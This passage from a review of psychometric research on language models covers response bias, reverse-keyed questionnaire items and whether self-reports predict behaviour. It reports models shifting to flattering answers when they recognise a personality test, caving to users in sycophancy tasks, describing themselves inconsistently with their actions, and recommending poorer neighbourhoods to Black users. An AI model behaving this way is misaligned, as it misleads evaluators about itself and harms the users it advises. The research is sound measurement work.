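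The pattern of missing answers alone was also enough to identify the model in 67% to 78% of cases. After up to five attempts, 13.3% of items still had no valid answer, because the model refused, replied that the item didn't apply to an AI or gave unusable text. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models often left items on extraversion and emotional stability unanswered, but rarely those on social dominance and sadistic impulses.

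Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 Russian-language questionnaires to 22 models at several temperatures. Personality scores hardly changed between runs, while depression and anxiety scores varied more. They point out that people's symptoms also fluctuate more than their personalities. But they measured variability as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and some of the largest values came from symptom scales with very low means, so the low means may explain part of the difference.

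These studies show that models have recognisable ways of answering, but these need not be traits. If one model tended to choose 4 whatever the item was about, and another tended to choose 2, their profiles would be stable and a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly.

*MindShift* (2025) concludes that the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, is a valid measure of personality traits in language models. When prompts included text meant to raise or lower a particular scale, the scores of large instruction-tuned models moved in the expected direction in 95% to 100% of cases. But a good actor would pass the same test, and the actor's score in a role wouldn't measure the actor's own personality. The MMPI's built-in checks are more useful here. One of them counts contradictory answers to paired items, and the models that exceeded its usual human limit were also the ones with untrustworthy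 reliability figures.

### Separating the two

A test can separate a trait from a habit of answering if it includes items on which the two lead to different answers. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, because agreement indicates more of the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreement indicates less. An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas a respondent with a habit of agreeing agrees with both.

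Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into a measurement model. Respondent *i*'s answer to item *j* is

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, bᵢ is the response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so reverse-keying flips the trait's effect on the answer without changing the effect of the bias.

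Let F be a respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reversal. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves

F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = m + (F − R)/2, bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

On a neuroticism scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint m is 3. A model with F = 4.2 and R = 3.8 would have a trait estimate of 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, close to the middle, and a bias of 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0, a full point towards agreement. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model 4.2 and call it neurotic, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would reverse 3.8 to get 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and call it calm. The gap between these two scores is always twice the bias.

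The same reasoning applies to choice tasks. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers risk and a model that prefers the letter B give identical answers. Varying whether the risky lottery is A or B makes their answers differ. Meyer and colleagues call the share of items on which trait and bias lead to opposite answers "response orthogonality". A test is fully orthogonal when half its items are reverse-keyed.

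The model also gives a way to compare the two influences across a group of respondents. People who differ mainly in the trait have a high F with a low R or the reverse, so F and R correlate negatively. Respondents who differ mainly in bias have a high F with a high R, and the correlation is positive. If trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, F and R each have a variance of σ²(trait) + σ²(bias), and their covariance is σ²(bias) − σ²(trait). The correlation is

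ρ = (σ²(bias) − σ²(trait)) / (σ²(bias) + σ²(trait)),

and rearranging it gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2.

A correlation of −1 means all the variation comes from the trait, 0 means the trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means all of it comes from bias.

### What 56 models did

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 instruction-tuned models without persona prompts. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary, including models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok families. The models took the IPIP-NEO, which 20,993 people had already completed. They also took a set of risk questionnaires and gambling tasks with data from 1,507 people. There were 29 instruments in total, counting each trait or task separately. In the main analysis, each item was presented in a fresh prompt at temperature zero.

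The IPIP-NEO suits the test because 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The correlations between F and R were:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Measured by the bias share, response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave every item the same number, but the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, which language models can misread, but leaving out the negated items changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

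Some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so the bias was not simply a tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that it comes from the eagerness to please that instruction tuning can produce. Each model's bias was also fairly stable in size and direction, especially within one type of questionnaire. A stable bias would help a classifier recognise a model, so these results are compatible with those of *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*.

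The 81% to 90% is a share of the differences between models' scores, not the portion of each model's score that is false, so it depends on how much the models differ in the trait as well as on how biased they are. If developers trained every chatbot to the same high level of agreeableness, the trait would contribute nothing to the differences and the bias share would be 100%, even though a balanced test would still describe each chatbot correctly. Most of the 56 models had similar trait estimates, near the midpoint. The result therefore casts the most doubt on comparisons between models, because a ranking of these models on a test with only forward-keyed items would mostly reflect their habits of answering.

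### Why one-sided tests look reliable

Across the 29 instruments, the higher the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between the models' answers to different items (a relationship of −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, that average was 0.61, and alpha, which is calculated from it, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average fell to about zero, and alpha went as low as −0.52 on one task. The relationship was much weaker in people, at −0.41, and their answers stayed consistent on the balanced instruments.

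The measurement model explains why. Before calculating alpha, the scorer reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items, which also reverses the bias in them. Two items with the same keying then share both trait and bias, so their covariance is σ²(trait) + σ²(bias). For two items with opposite keying it is σ²(trait) − σ²(bias). On a test with only forward-keyed items, the bias adds to the consistency of every pair. On a balanced test with k items the average covariance works out as

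σ²(trait) − σ²(bias)/(k − 1).

If the trait contributes 0.1 to the variance and bias contributes 0.9, roughly as in the models, the average covariance between items is 1.0 on a ten-item test with only forward-keyed items. On a balanced ten-item test, it is 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0, so the apparent reliability disappears. If the trait contributes 0.9 and bias 0.1, roughly as in people, balancing the test lowers the average covariance only from 1.0 to about 0.89.

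A high alpha on a one-sided test is therefore almost useless as evidence about a language model. Li and colleagues found alphas of 0.91 to 0.96 for GPT-4o, which are in the range that the 56 models produced on one-sided tests, where most of the consistency came from bias. The gambling tasks showed the same pattern as the questionnaires, so replacing self-description with choices doesn't solve the problem.

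Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten combinations of conditions. They kept earlier items in the prompt or removed them, took answers from probabilities or from generated text, and reversed the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. It was about equally strong among smaller and larger open models.

### Are the best models still biased?

Among the open models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any of the five traits. The ten proprietary models had an average absolute bias of 0.23 across the instruments with both kinds of item, compared with 0.48 for the open models. On the IPIP-NEO, their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the human level on openness and extraversion, and was between those levels on neuroticism.

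Meyer and colleagues go further and place even the most capable models outside the human range. They compare each model with the average person, whose bias is only 0.09, because averaging removes the random noise in individual answers. But averaging also lets people who tend to agree cancel out people who tend to disagree, so the average person is less biased than most actual people. The comparison with the median individual seems fairer to the models, although noise may make individuals look somewhat more biased than they are. By that standard, the most capable models are still more biased than people on some traits but no longer fall outside the human range. There are only ten models in this group, too few for a firm estimate, and Meyer and colleagues treat the group's results as descriptive.

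Average bias across all models was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality questionnaire. The paper suggests this may be because training data contains more material about personality tests. If so, a good result on a famous questionnaire may not carry over to an obscure one.

The study also covers only two domains, personality and risk, and only instruction-tuned models. Its measurement model leaves out other answering habits, such as a preference for the middle or the ends of the scale. Most importantly for simulated respondents, the study tested default models at temperature zero, so it did not measure how a model answers when it plays a described person.

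### The missing factors

Psychologists can also test whether answers reflect the intended traits by examining the correlations among all the items at once. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why a group of answers rises and falls together. If people who start conversations also tend to enjoy parties and seek out company, a single factor, extraversion, can account for all three. An item's loading on a factor measures how strongly its answers move with that factor. On a good Big Five questionnaire, the extraversion items load strongly on one factor and close to zero on the other four. The forward-keyed items load positively and the reverse-keyed items negatively. A pure response bias would instead produce a factor on which both kinds of item load in the same direction.

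Exploratory factor analysis derives the factors from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well that grouping reproduces the observed correlations.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave the 60-item HEXACO and a questionnaire on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty to 365 people and three GPT models. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each model at randomly chosen temperatures. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had too little shared structure to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO, the confirmatory analysis had a mediocre fit for the people, produced impossible correlations greater than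 1 for GPT-3.5, and failed to reach a solution for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis found plausible factors in the human answers, with one more than the expected six, but the models' factors did not match the human structure.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure the same things in these models as in people, and that the traits may not exist in the models. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. All the answers from one model came from the same prompt, so they differed only because of random sampling. If a model is one individual, those differences are measurement error, which should not form personality factors even if the individual has a personality. Peereboom and colleagues assumed that a model is more like a population, and they acknowledge that this assumption matters, since nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual.

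*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answer the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different personas, which gives the factors more variation to explain. It then applied principal component analysis, a method closely related to exploratory factor analysis. No model's answers grouped the items into the five clear sets found in people. Forward- and reverse-keyed items had opposite loadings to some extent only in GPT-4's answers.

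The researchers also tried the method that Li and colleagues later used, fixing the first answer and letting the model continue. On this questionnaire, which has items keyed both ways, GPT-4 separated forward- from reverse-keyed items even less well than it had with personas, and Llama 2's answers formed two components instead of five. The good results in *AI Psychometrics* therefore look more like a product of its one-sided items.

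The same study had already measured response bias on another Big Five questionnaire, which a million people had taken online. The study's index equals F + R − 6, which is twice the bias b in the equations above. GPT-4's index was 0.6, a bias of 0.3 scale points, which was higher than that of 89% of the people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had an index of about 1.5, a bias of about 0.75 points.

### Answers that look good

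Reverse-keyed items can't expose every kind of false answer. Someone who wants to seem calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", just as a calm person would. In the equations, this lowers F, raises R and doesn't change the bias estimate. So Meyer and colleagues' model counts social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, as part of the trait. Its trait estimate reflects everything in the answers that follows the direction of the items, whether the respondent has the trait or is only presenting itself that way.

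Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a large effect of this kind. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a new session. When GPT-4 received one item at a time, its scores were fairly close to the midpoint of 3. When it received 20 at a time, they all moved in the flattering direction:

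| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

All the models shifted in this direction, but by very different amounts. Increasing the number of items per prompt from one to ten shifted scores by 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4.

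Salecha and colleagues think the models recognise that they are taking a personality test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the prompt stated that the item came from a Big Five survey, GPT-4's answers shifted even with one item, by about as much as with five. In a longer batch, answers could also change because each one becomes context for the next, but that can't explain a shift with only one item.

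A growing habit of agreeing can't fully explain the shift either. If it did, the flattering shift would have reversed when Salecha and colleagues negated all the items. It only shrank to 0.54 standard deviations, about half its former size.

The finding may also partly explain why the 56 models' trait estimates were so close to the middle in the main analysis by Meyer and colleagues. That analysis used one item per prompt, the condition that produced the least flattering scores in Salecha's experiment. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* also sent its items one by one, but its instructions described the task as a test. Its models scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and varied less.

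A model that gives more flattering answers than the person it simulates would give is simulating that person inaccurately. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* compared the scores of 1,000 personas, built from the demographics of real people, with those people's own scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave answers skewed towards the desirable end of every trait. They were least accurate for people who were disagreeable, careless, introverted, anxious or closed to new experience. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites work in which models avoided endorsing less respectable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but expressed them when asked indirect questions set in a context. Indirect questions may therefore sometimes avoid the bias towards flattering answers, although a balanced questionnaire cannot.

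### Different respondents, different results

The favourable and unfavourable studies seem to contradict each other partly because they treat different things as respondents.

| Study | What counts as a respondent | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | A self-description and wording given to one model | Consistent trait scores in large tuned models |
| Li and colleagues | A run with a random first answer | Consistent scores on one-sided scales |
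| Peereboom and colleagues | A run at a random temperature | No human factor structure |
| *Challenging the Validity* | A persona given to one model | No clean five factors |
| Meyer and colleagues | A default model | Differences mostly due to response bias |

Serapio-García et al. and Meyer et al. can both be right. Serapio-García et al. varied the character and kept the model the same, while Meyer et al. compared models without giving them a character. A model may have no marked personality of its own and still play an extravert and an introvert consistently.

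The formula for balanced tests supports this reading. The IPIP-NEO has nearly as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, so the alphas should have been near zero or negative if the 1,250 simulated respondents had differed mainly in bias. They were above 0.9 in Flan-PaLM. Some were negative in the untuned PaLM, as expected when bias outweighs the trait.

*Challenging the Validity* also used personas, however, and found no clean factors. The results differ partly because the two papers used different standards. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly tested whether scale scores agreed with other scale scores, which does not require five separate factors. A generally pleasant persona could raise openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion together and lower neuroticism, and all five scales would still have high alphas. There is some sign of this in their figures. In Flan-PaLM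 540B, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90. The average correlation between different traits, ignoring the sign, was 0.51 lower, at about 0.39, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 0.56. *Limited Ability* likewise found that when GPT-4 played generic characters, its Big Five traits correlated much more strongly with one another than people's do.

Internal consistency also depends on how the persona is described. When GPT-4 played the generic characters in *Limited Ability*, described by their habits and tastes, all 13 scales reached an alpha of 0.70, but only four did with demographic descriptions. Age, income and education are poor predictors of personality, so the model has little basis for answering one persona's extraversion items differently from another's. Real people with the same demographics still differ in extraversion, and each of them answers fairly consistently. This is a problem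 for silicon samples, which usually rely on demographic descriptions.

Calculating F and R separately for each persona, using existing data from the persona studies, could settle part of the question. Where a questionnaire has too few reverse-keyed items for that, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items without changing their wording, though they have not tested this. Reversing the scale on every item did not help in their experiments, because it left no contrast between items that could be used to separate the trait from the bias.

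## Do questionnaire scores predict what the model does?

A model that stays in character across 300 questionnaire items may still act out of character when it has to make a choice, and most people who use a score care about the choice. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will abandon a correct answer because a user disagrees. Asking the chatbot ten questions takes seconds, while studying its behaviour in thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. The answers are useful if they predict that behaviour, even if response bias contributes to them, but high reliability alone doesn't make them useful.

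Language models should be compared with people, in whom broad traits predict single acts poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human research in which correlations between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20. At that level, the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behaviour. If both are normally distributed, someone who is above average on the trait has about a 56% chance of being above average on the behaviour, compared with 50% by guessing. Personality traits are meant to describe how someone behaves across many situations, and any one act also depends heavily on the situation. A correlation near zero in a language model is therefore less of a failure than it sounds, and a study needs many observations to distinguish it from the human figure.

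### Personality scores and four laboratory tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models then did text versions of four psychological tasks:

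- **Risk-taking.** In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. Good cards add points, while a bad card takes points away and ends the game. The model chooses how many cards to turn over.
- **Implicit bias.** An implicit association test looks for associations that people may not admit to or even notice. The model had to write "Black" or "White" after each word in a list that included peace, violence, love and hatred. The score measures how unevenly it assigned the pleasant and unpleasant words.
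- **Honesty about its own knowledge.** The model answered a factual question in one word and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. It then saw its answer again and gave a second rating. Half of the questions contained invented names.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. A sycophantic model switches.

The honesty task produces two of the five measures, which are how well confidence matches accuracy and how well the two ratings agree. Han and colleagues used research on people to set an expected direction for most combinations of trait and measure. For example, agreeable people should conform more, and people with good self-regulation should take fewer risks. Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks under 27 conditions, combining three system prompts (general instructions placed before the task),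 three temperatures and three repetitions. The researchers then tested, for each model, whether higher trait scores went with more or less of each behaviour.

About 24% of these links were statistically significant, and 52% of the significant ones went in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among all the links, significant or not, the share that matched the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Only the Qwen3 figure was clearly better than chance.

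Scores and behaviour were at least somewhat related, since more of the links were significant than the 5% or so expected by chance. But knowing how a trait works in people didn't help predict how it would work in most of the models.

The design also made a human-like link hard to find. The differences within one model came only from sampling and three very general system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team, later used the same kinds of settings and compared a model's Big Five scores across two conversations. When the settings were identical, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.10. If a fluctuation in agreeableness doesn't carry over to the next conversation, it is unlikely to predict behaviour there. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence on whether a model with a higher average score behaves differently from a model with a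 lower one.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung and colleagues compared models with one another and replaced the laboratory tasks with requests that users might make. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, with each item in its own prompt and five runs per model. The comparison covers 16 of these models because Centaur did not follow the instructions in the behavioural tasks well enough.

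The questionnaires were only moderately reliable. When the researchers reversed the answer options, the share of answers that stayed the same ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 1B on the racism scale to 91% for Qwen 2.5 14B on the sexism scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, kept between 62% and 86% of its answers. This measure is strict, because it counts a move from "somewhat agree" to "slightly agree" the same as a complete reversal. The models also ran at their default temperatures, so some answers would have changed even if the options had not been reversed.

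The questionnaires related to one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that scored higher on respect for authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the seemingly kind view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Jung and colleagues take this as evidence of convergent validity, but the evidence is thin. With 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant at the usual level, and none of these does. Some models may also agree with statements more readily than others, whatever the statements say, which could produce the two positive correlations but not the negative one.

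The tests of behaviour worked as follows:

- **Reference letters.** Each model wrote letters for 24 women called Kelly and 24 men called Joseph, with matching ages and occupations. The score compared how often stereotypically male words (such as "ambitious" or "brilliant") and stereotypically female words (such as "warm" or "diligent") appeared in the two sets of letters.
- **Housing advice.** A user who described themselves as white or Black asked which neighbourhoods to move to in one of ten American cities, and the model picked five from a list of 20. The researchers rated each neighbourhood on seven indicators, including income, rent and unemployment. The score was the average difference between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and to Black users.
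- **Moral advice.** The models advised on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a particular moral value, and its judgements matched human ones in 88% of a sample.

None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. For moral values, the correlations with behaviour were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism, they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in their behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote some of the most stereotyped letters.

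The negative correlations are less certain than the absence of positive ones, because each behavioural score has a weakness. The sexism score uses a list of "communal" words, counted as stereotypically female, that includes "him" and "her" but not "his". The phrase "her work" in a letter about Kelly therefore adds a communal word, while "his work" in a letter about Joseph does not. This raises every model's sexism score, by an amount that depends partly on how often the model uses pronouns.

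In the housing task, the gap grew with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Gemma 3 1B had almost no gap (0.01), possibly because a very small model contains too little information about the neighbourhoods of Chicago or Dallas to match them to a user's race. Larger models may both contain more information about cities and be better trained to reject racist statements, which would produce a negative correlation even if neither affected the other. In the moral task, the models' fairness scores ranged only from 0.59 to 0.71, and some models' scores varied between runs by a good part of that range.

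The housing result is still a serious reason to be cautious about relying on the questionnaire. Fifteen of the 16 models recommended clearly better-off neighbourhoods to white users, and a low racism score didn't mean that a model was an exception. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while an ordinary request for a letter or an address does not. The racism scale also covers different beliefs, such as the belief that Black Americans don't try hard enough, and a model can reject that belief while still associating Black users with poorer areas.

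### Would a questionnaire written for models do better?

Human questionnaires may fail because they ask about human traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 items on chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models each answered the items 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors, with alphas of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the models and had 151 people rate the behaviour in them.

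The models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of them, and the confidence interval included zero. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. Noisy ratings can't explain the overall result, because four of the five factors stayed near zero after correcting for the raters' unreliability. The scores also came from differences between models over many repetitions, so the objection about random fluctuations in *The Personality Illusion* doesn't apply.

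Contreras also had language models rate the same behaviour. On one factor, responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only a language model as the judge would have concluded that the self-reports predicted behaviour fairly well.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) gives some evidence against another possible explanation, that models have no steady behaviour to predict. It compared models' behavioural profiles when they made decisions in the first person, gave advice and carried out tasks. A model's profile in one kind of situation correlated at 0.76 on average with its profile in another, although the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. Yet questionnaire scores differed from the behavioural profiles by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was on rash action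 under strong emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were.

### Asking about a specific intention

Kocielnik and colleagues propose that the questions were too broad. If someone wants to know whether a person will go running on Saturday morning, asking "Do you intend to go running on Saturday morning?" should work better than asking whether the person is conscientious. This is the idea behind the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, intention is the immediate predictor of an act, and three beliefs feed into it:

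- the attitude towards the act (whether it would be good to do)
- the subjective norm (whether others expect it)
- perceived behavioural control (whether one is able to do it).

The questions name the act and its setting as exactly as possible. In people, intention and behaviour correlate at about 0.47 on average, more than twice the usual upper limit for broad traits.

For each of the four tasks from the earlier study, the researchers described two contrasting policies. In the card game, these were a loss-averse and a gain-seeking strategy. In the sycophancy task, they were independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. The questions in each run concerned only one policy. The model rated statements such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" from 1 to 7 and then did the task. The researchers scored how well its behaviour fitted the policy in the questions.

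The eleven models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model completed 54 runs per task, covering 27 combinations of settings with both policies. The prompts contained no instruction to act consistently with the models' answers.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged +0.40, within the human range, over the three volitional tasks (those in which a participant can deliberately choose how to act). It was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The correlation also varied widely between models. Over all four tasks, it averaged 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had endorsed.

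The Big Five Inventory predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. The best trait for each volitional task had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance, and two of them were in the wrong direction.

When the researchers compared the models' averages, models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game, as expected. But this was one of eight such comparisons, another was significant in the opposite direction to what was expected, and 11 models is a very small sample.

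### Did the model follow its own answers?

The questions about intentions had an advantage besides being specific. When the model made its choices, its context already contained a description of a policy and the model's own ratings of it. If a model has just rated independent judgement 7 out of 7, a choice that fits that rating may be the most probable continuation. The agreement would then show that the model continued the text coherently, but not necessarily that it had this tendency before the questionnaire.

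To check this, Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. The last column of this table is for separate conversations with persona prompts added.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
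| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The link for sycophancy disappeared. Most of the link for honesty remained, but it came mainly from three models with correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97, while seven others were at or below 0.15. When averaged over all the tasks, the link stayed clearly positive only for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

The behaviour itself shows what happened to sycophancy. Depending on which questions came first, the models behaved like this on average:

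| Questions before the task | Dilemmas in which the model gave in to the user | Cards turned over per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Independent judgement, or loss-averse play | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain, or gain-seeking play | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five Inventory | 17% | 13.2 |

Answering questions about independent judgement almost eliminated sycophancy. An auditor who ran the questionnaire and the behavioural test in one conversation would wrongly conclude that these models resist pressure from ordinary users. Even questions about deferring made the models defer less often than no questions did, so they weren't simply obeying the policy. The Big Five Inventory, which mentions neither user opinions nor card games, also changed both behaviours. Any questionnaire can therefore alter the behaviour it is supposed to predict, so a test of prediction needs to run the questionnaire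 and the behavioural test in separate conversations.

The figure for implicit bias looks like the strongest and most stable result, but its meaning is less clear. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models that report stronger intentions to be unbiased produce more stereotyped associations, and they compare this with people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire.

A simpler reading is possible because of how the study scores behaviour. Suppose a model gives stereotyped associations 90% of the time, whatever the questionnaire contains. Its behaviour then scores 0.1 for fit with the policy "unbiased categorisation" and 0.9 for fit with "fast intuitive categorisation". If the model rates the unbiased policy 6 and the intuitive one 4, all its runs fall near two points, (6, 0.1) and (4, 0.9), and the correlation is close to −1 even though the behaviour never changed. The result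 would mean only that the model consistently endorses the unbiased policy more strongly but acts on the intuitive one.

The study's checks support this reading. The models' associations hardly differed between conditions. When the researchers compared each pair of runs using the raw bias scores, they found a weak positive correlation of 0.16.

Clusters of this kind also affect the +0.40 correlation. In the honesty and sycophancy tasks, most of the correlation came from the difference between the two policies, and there was little relationship among runs that used the same policy. The 54 runs of one model are therefore closer to a single comparison, and the narrow confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.43 overstates how much evidence there is. The card game had the smallest correlation of the three tasks, but unlike the other two, its correlation held among runs with the same policy, and it rose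 to 0.46 in the paired comparison. It was still weak when the questions and the game were in separate conversations.

Self-reported honesty is still the best candidate for a score that predicts behaviour elsewhere, at least in a few models. Kocielnik and colleagues call this finding provisional because the two policies in the honesty task, calibrated confidence and stable confidence, are not opposites, and the paired check doesn't work for them.

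### What persona prompts change

The models discussed so far had no assigned persona. A persona prompt might shape both a model's answers and its actions, and researchers who use models to simulate people depend on it doing both.

Han and colleagues tested the idea with prompts built from words that describe an agreeable person, using three established ways of writing such prompts. They then used logistic regression to predict whether a run had used the persona, separately from the questionnaire scores and from the behaviour. The coefficient β is the change in log-odds per standard deviation of the predictor, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β. That increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (β = 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (β = 0.03).

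The contrast held for all three ways of writing the prompt. The coefficients for agreeableness ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4, and those for sycophancy from −0.05 to 0.32. The largest effect on sycophancy was statistically significant but small. Similarly, a persona with strong self-regulation raised the self-regulation score but had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

The questionnaire was an easier test than the dilemmas because a model whose prompt describes it as kind and cooperative can score high on agreeableness by rephrasing the description. To change its answer to a dilemma, the model would have to work out what a kind and cooperative person does when someone disagrees. In people, agreeableness has only a modest influence on that, and a very agreeable person might also hold firm on a moral question. The near-zero effect on sycophancy shows that a large shift in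 a questionnaire score is no evidence of a matching shift in what the model does. Prompts may still be able to change behaviour, and those that give a role-based agent a specific bias are a more direct attempt.

Kocielnik and colleagues used a different kind of persona: 30 short descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower or a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. These made the self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between a model's stated intentions in separate conversations rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and the correlation for its attitudes rose from 0.62 to 0.76. Openness gained the most, rising from 0.01 to 0.61, while conscientiousness barely changed, from 0.03 to 0.06. The descriptions mostly cover occupations and interests, which suggest how curious someone is but not how tidy they are.

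The link between self-reports and behaviour did not return in any model that had lost it in separate conversations, and it weakened in the two models that had kept it. The descriptions gave the models little reason to defer to a user or to gamble, so a large effect would have been surprising. Still, unstable self-reports cannot fully explain the earlier failures, because stabilising them did not make them predict behaviour.

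Serapio-García and colleagues had found that questionnaire scores agreed with the personality expressed in social media posts written under the same persona prompts. This is compatible with these results, because a post written in character is also a self-description, and the persona prompt supplies the material for both the post and the questionnaire answers. But to turn over cards or stand by a moral judgement, the model has to apply the character to a situation the prompt doesn't describe. Agreement between a persona's answers and its writing is therefore weak support for using the same persona to predict choices.

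## Do models show the cognitive biases found in people?

Experiments on cognitive biases measure a model's choices, while questionnaires rely on its descriptions of itself, which may have little to do with what it does. The researcher presents one decision in two versions and checks whether the choice changes when it shouldn't. Psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1970s, so the model's results can be compared with human ones.

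### How a bias experiment works

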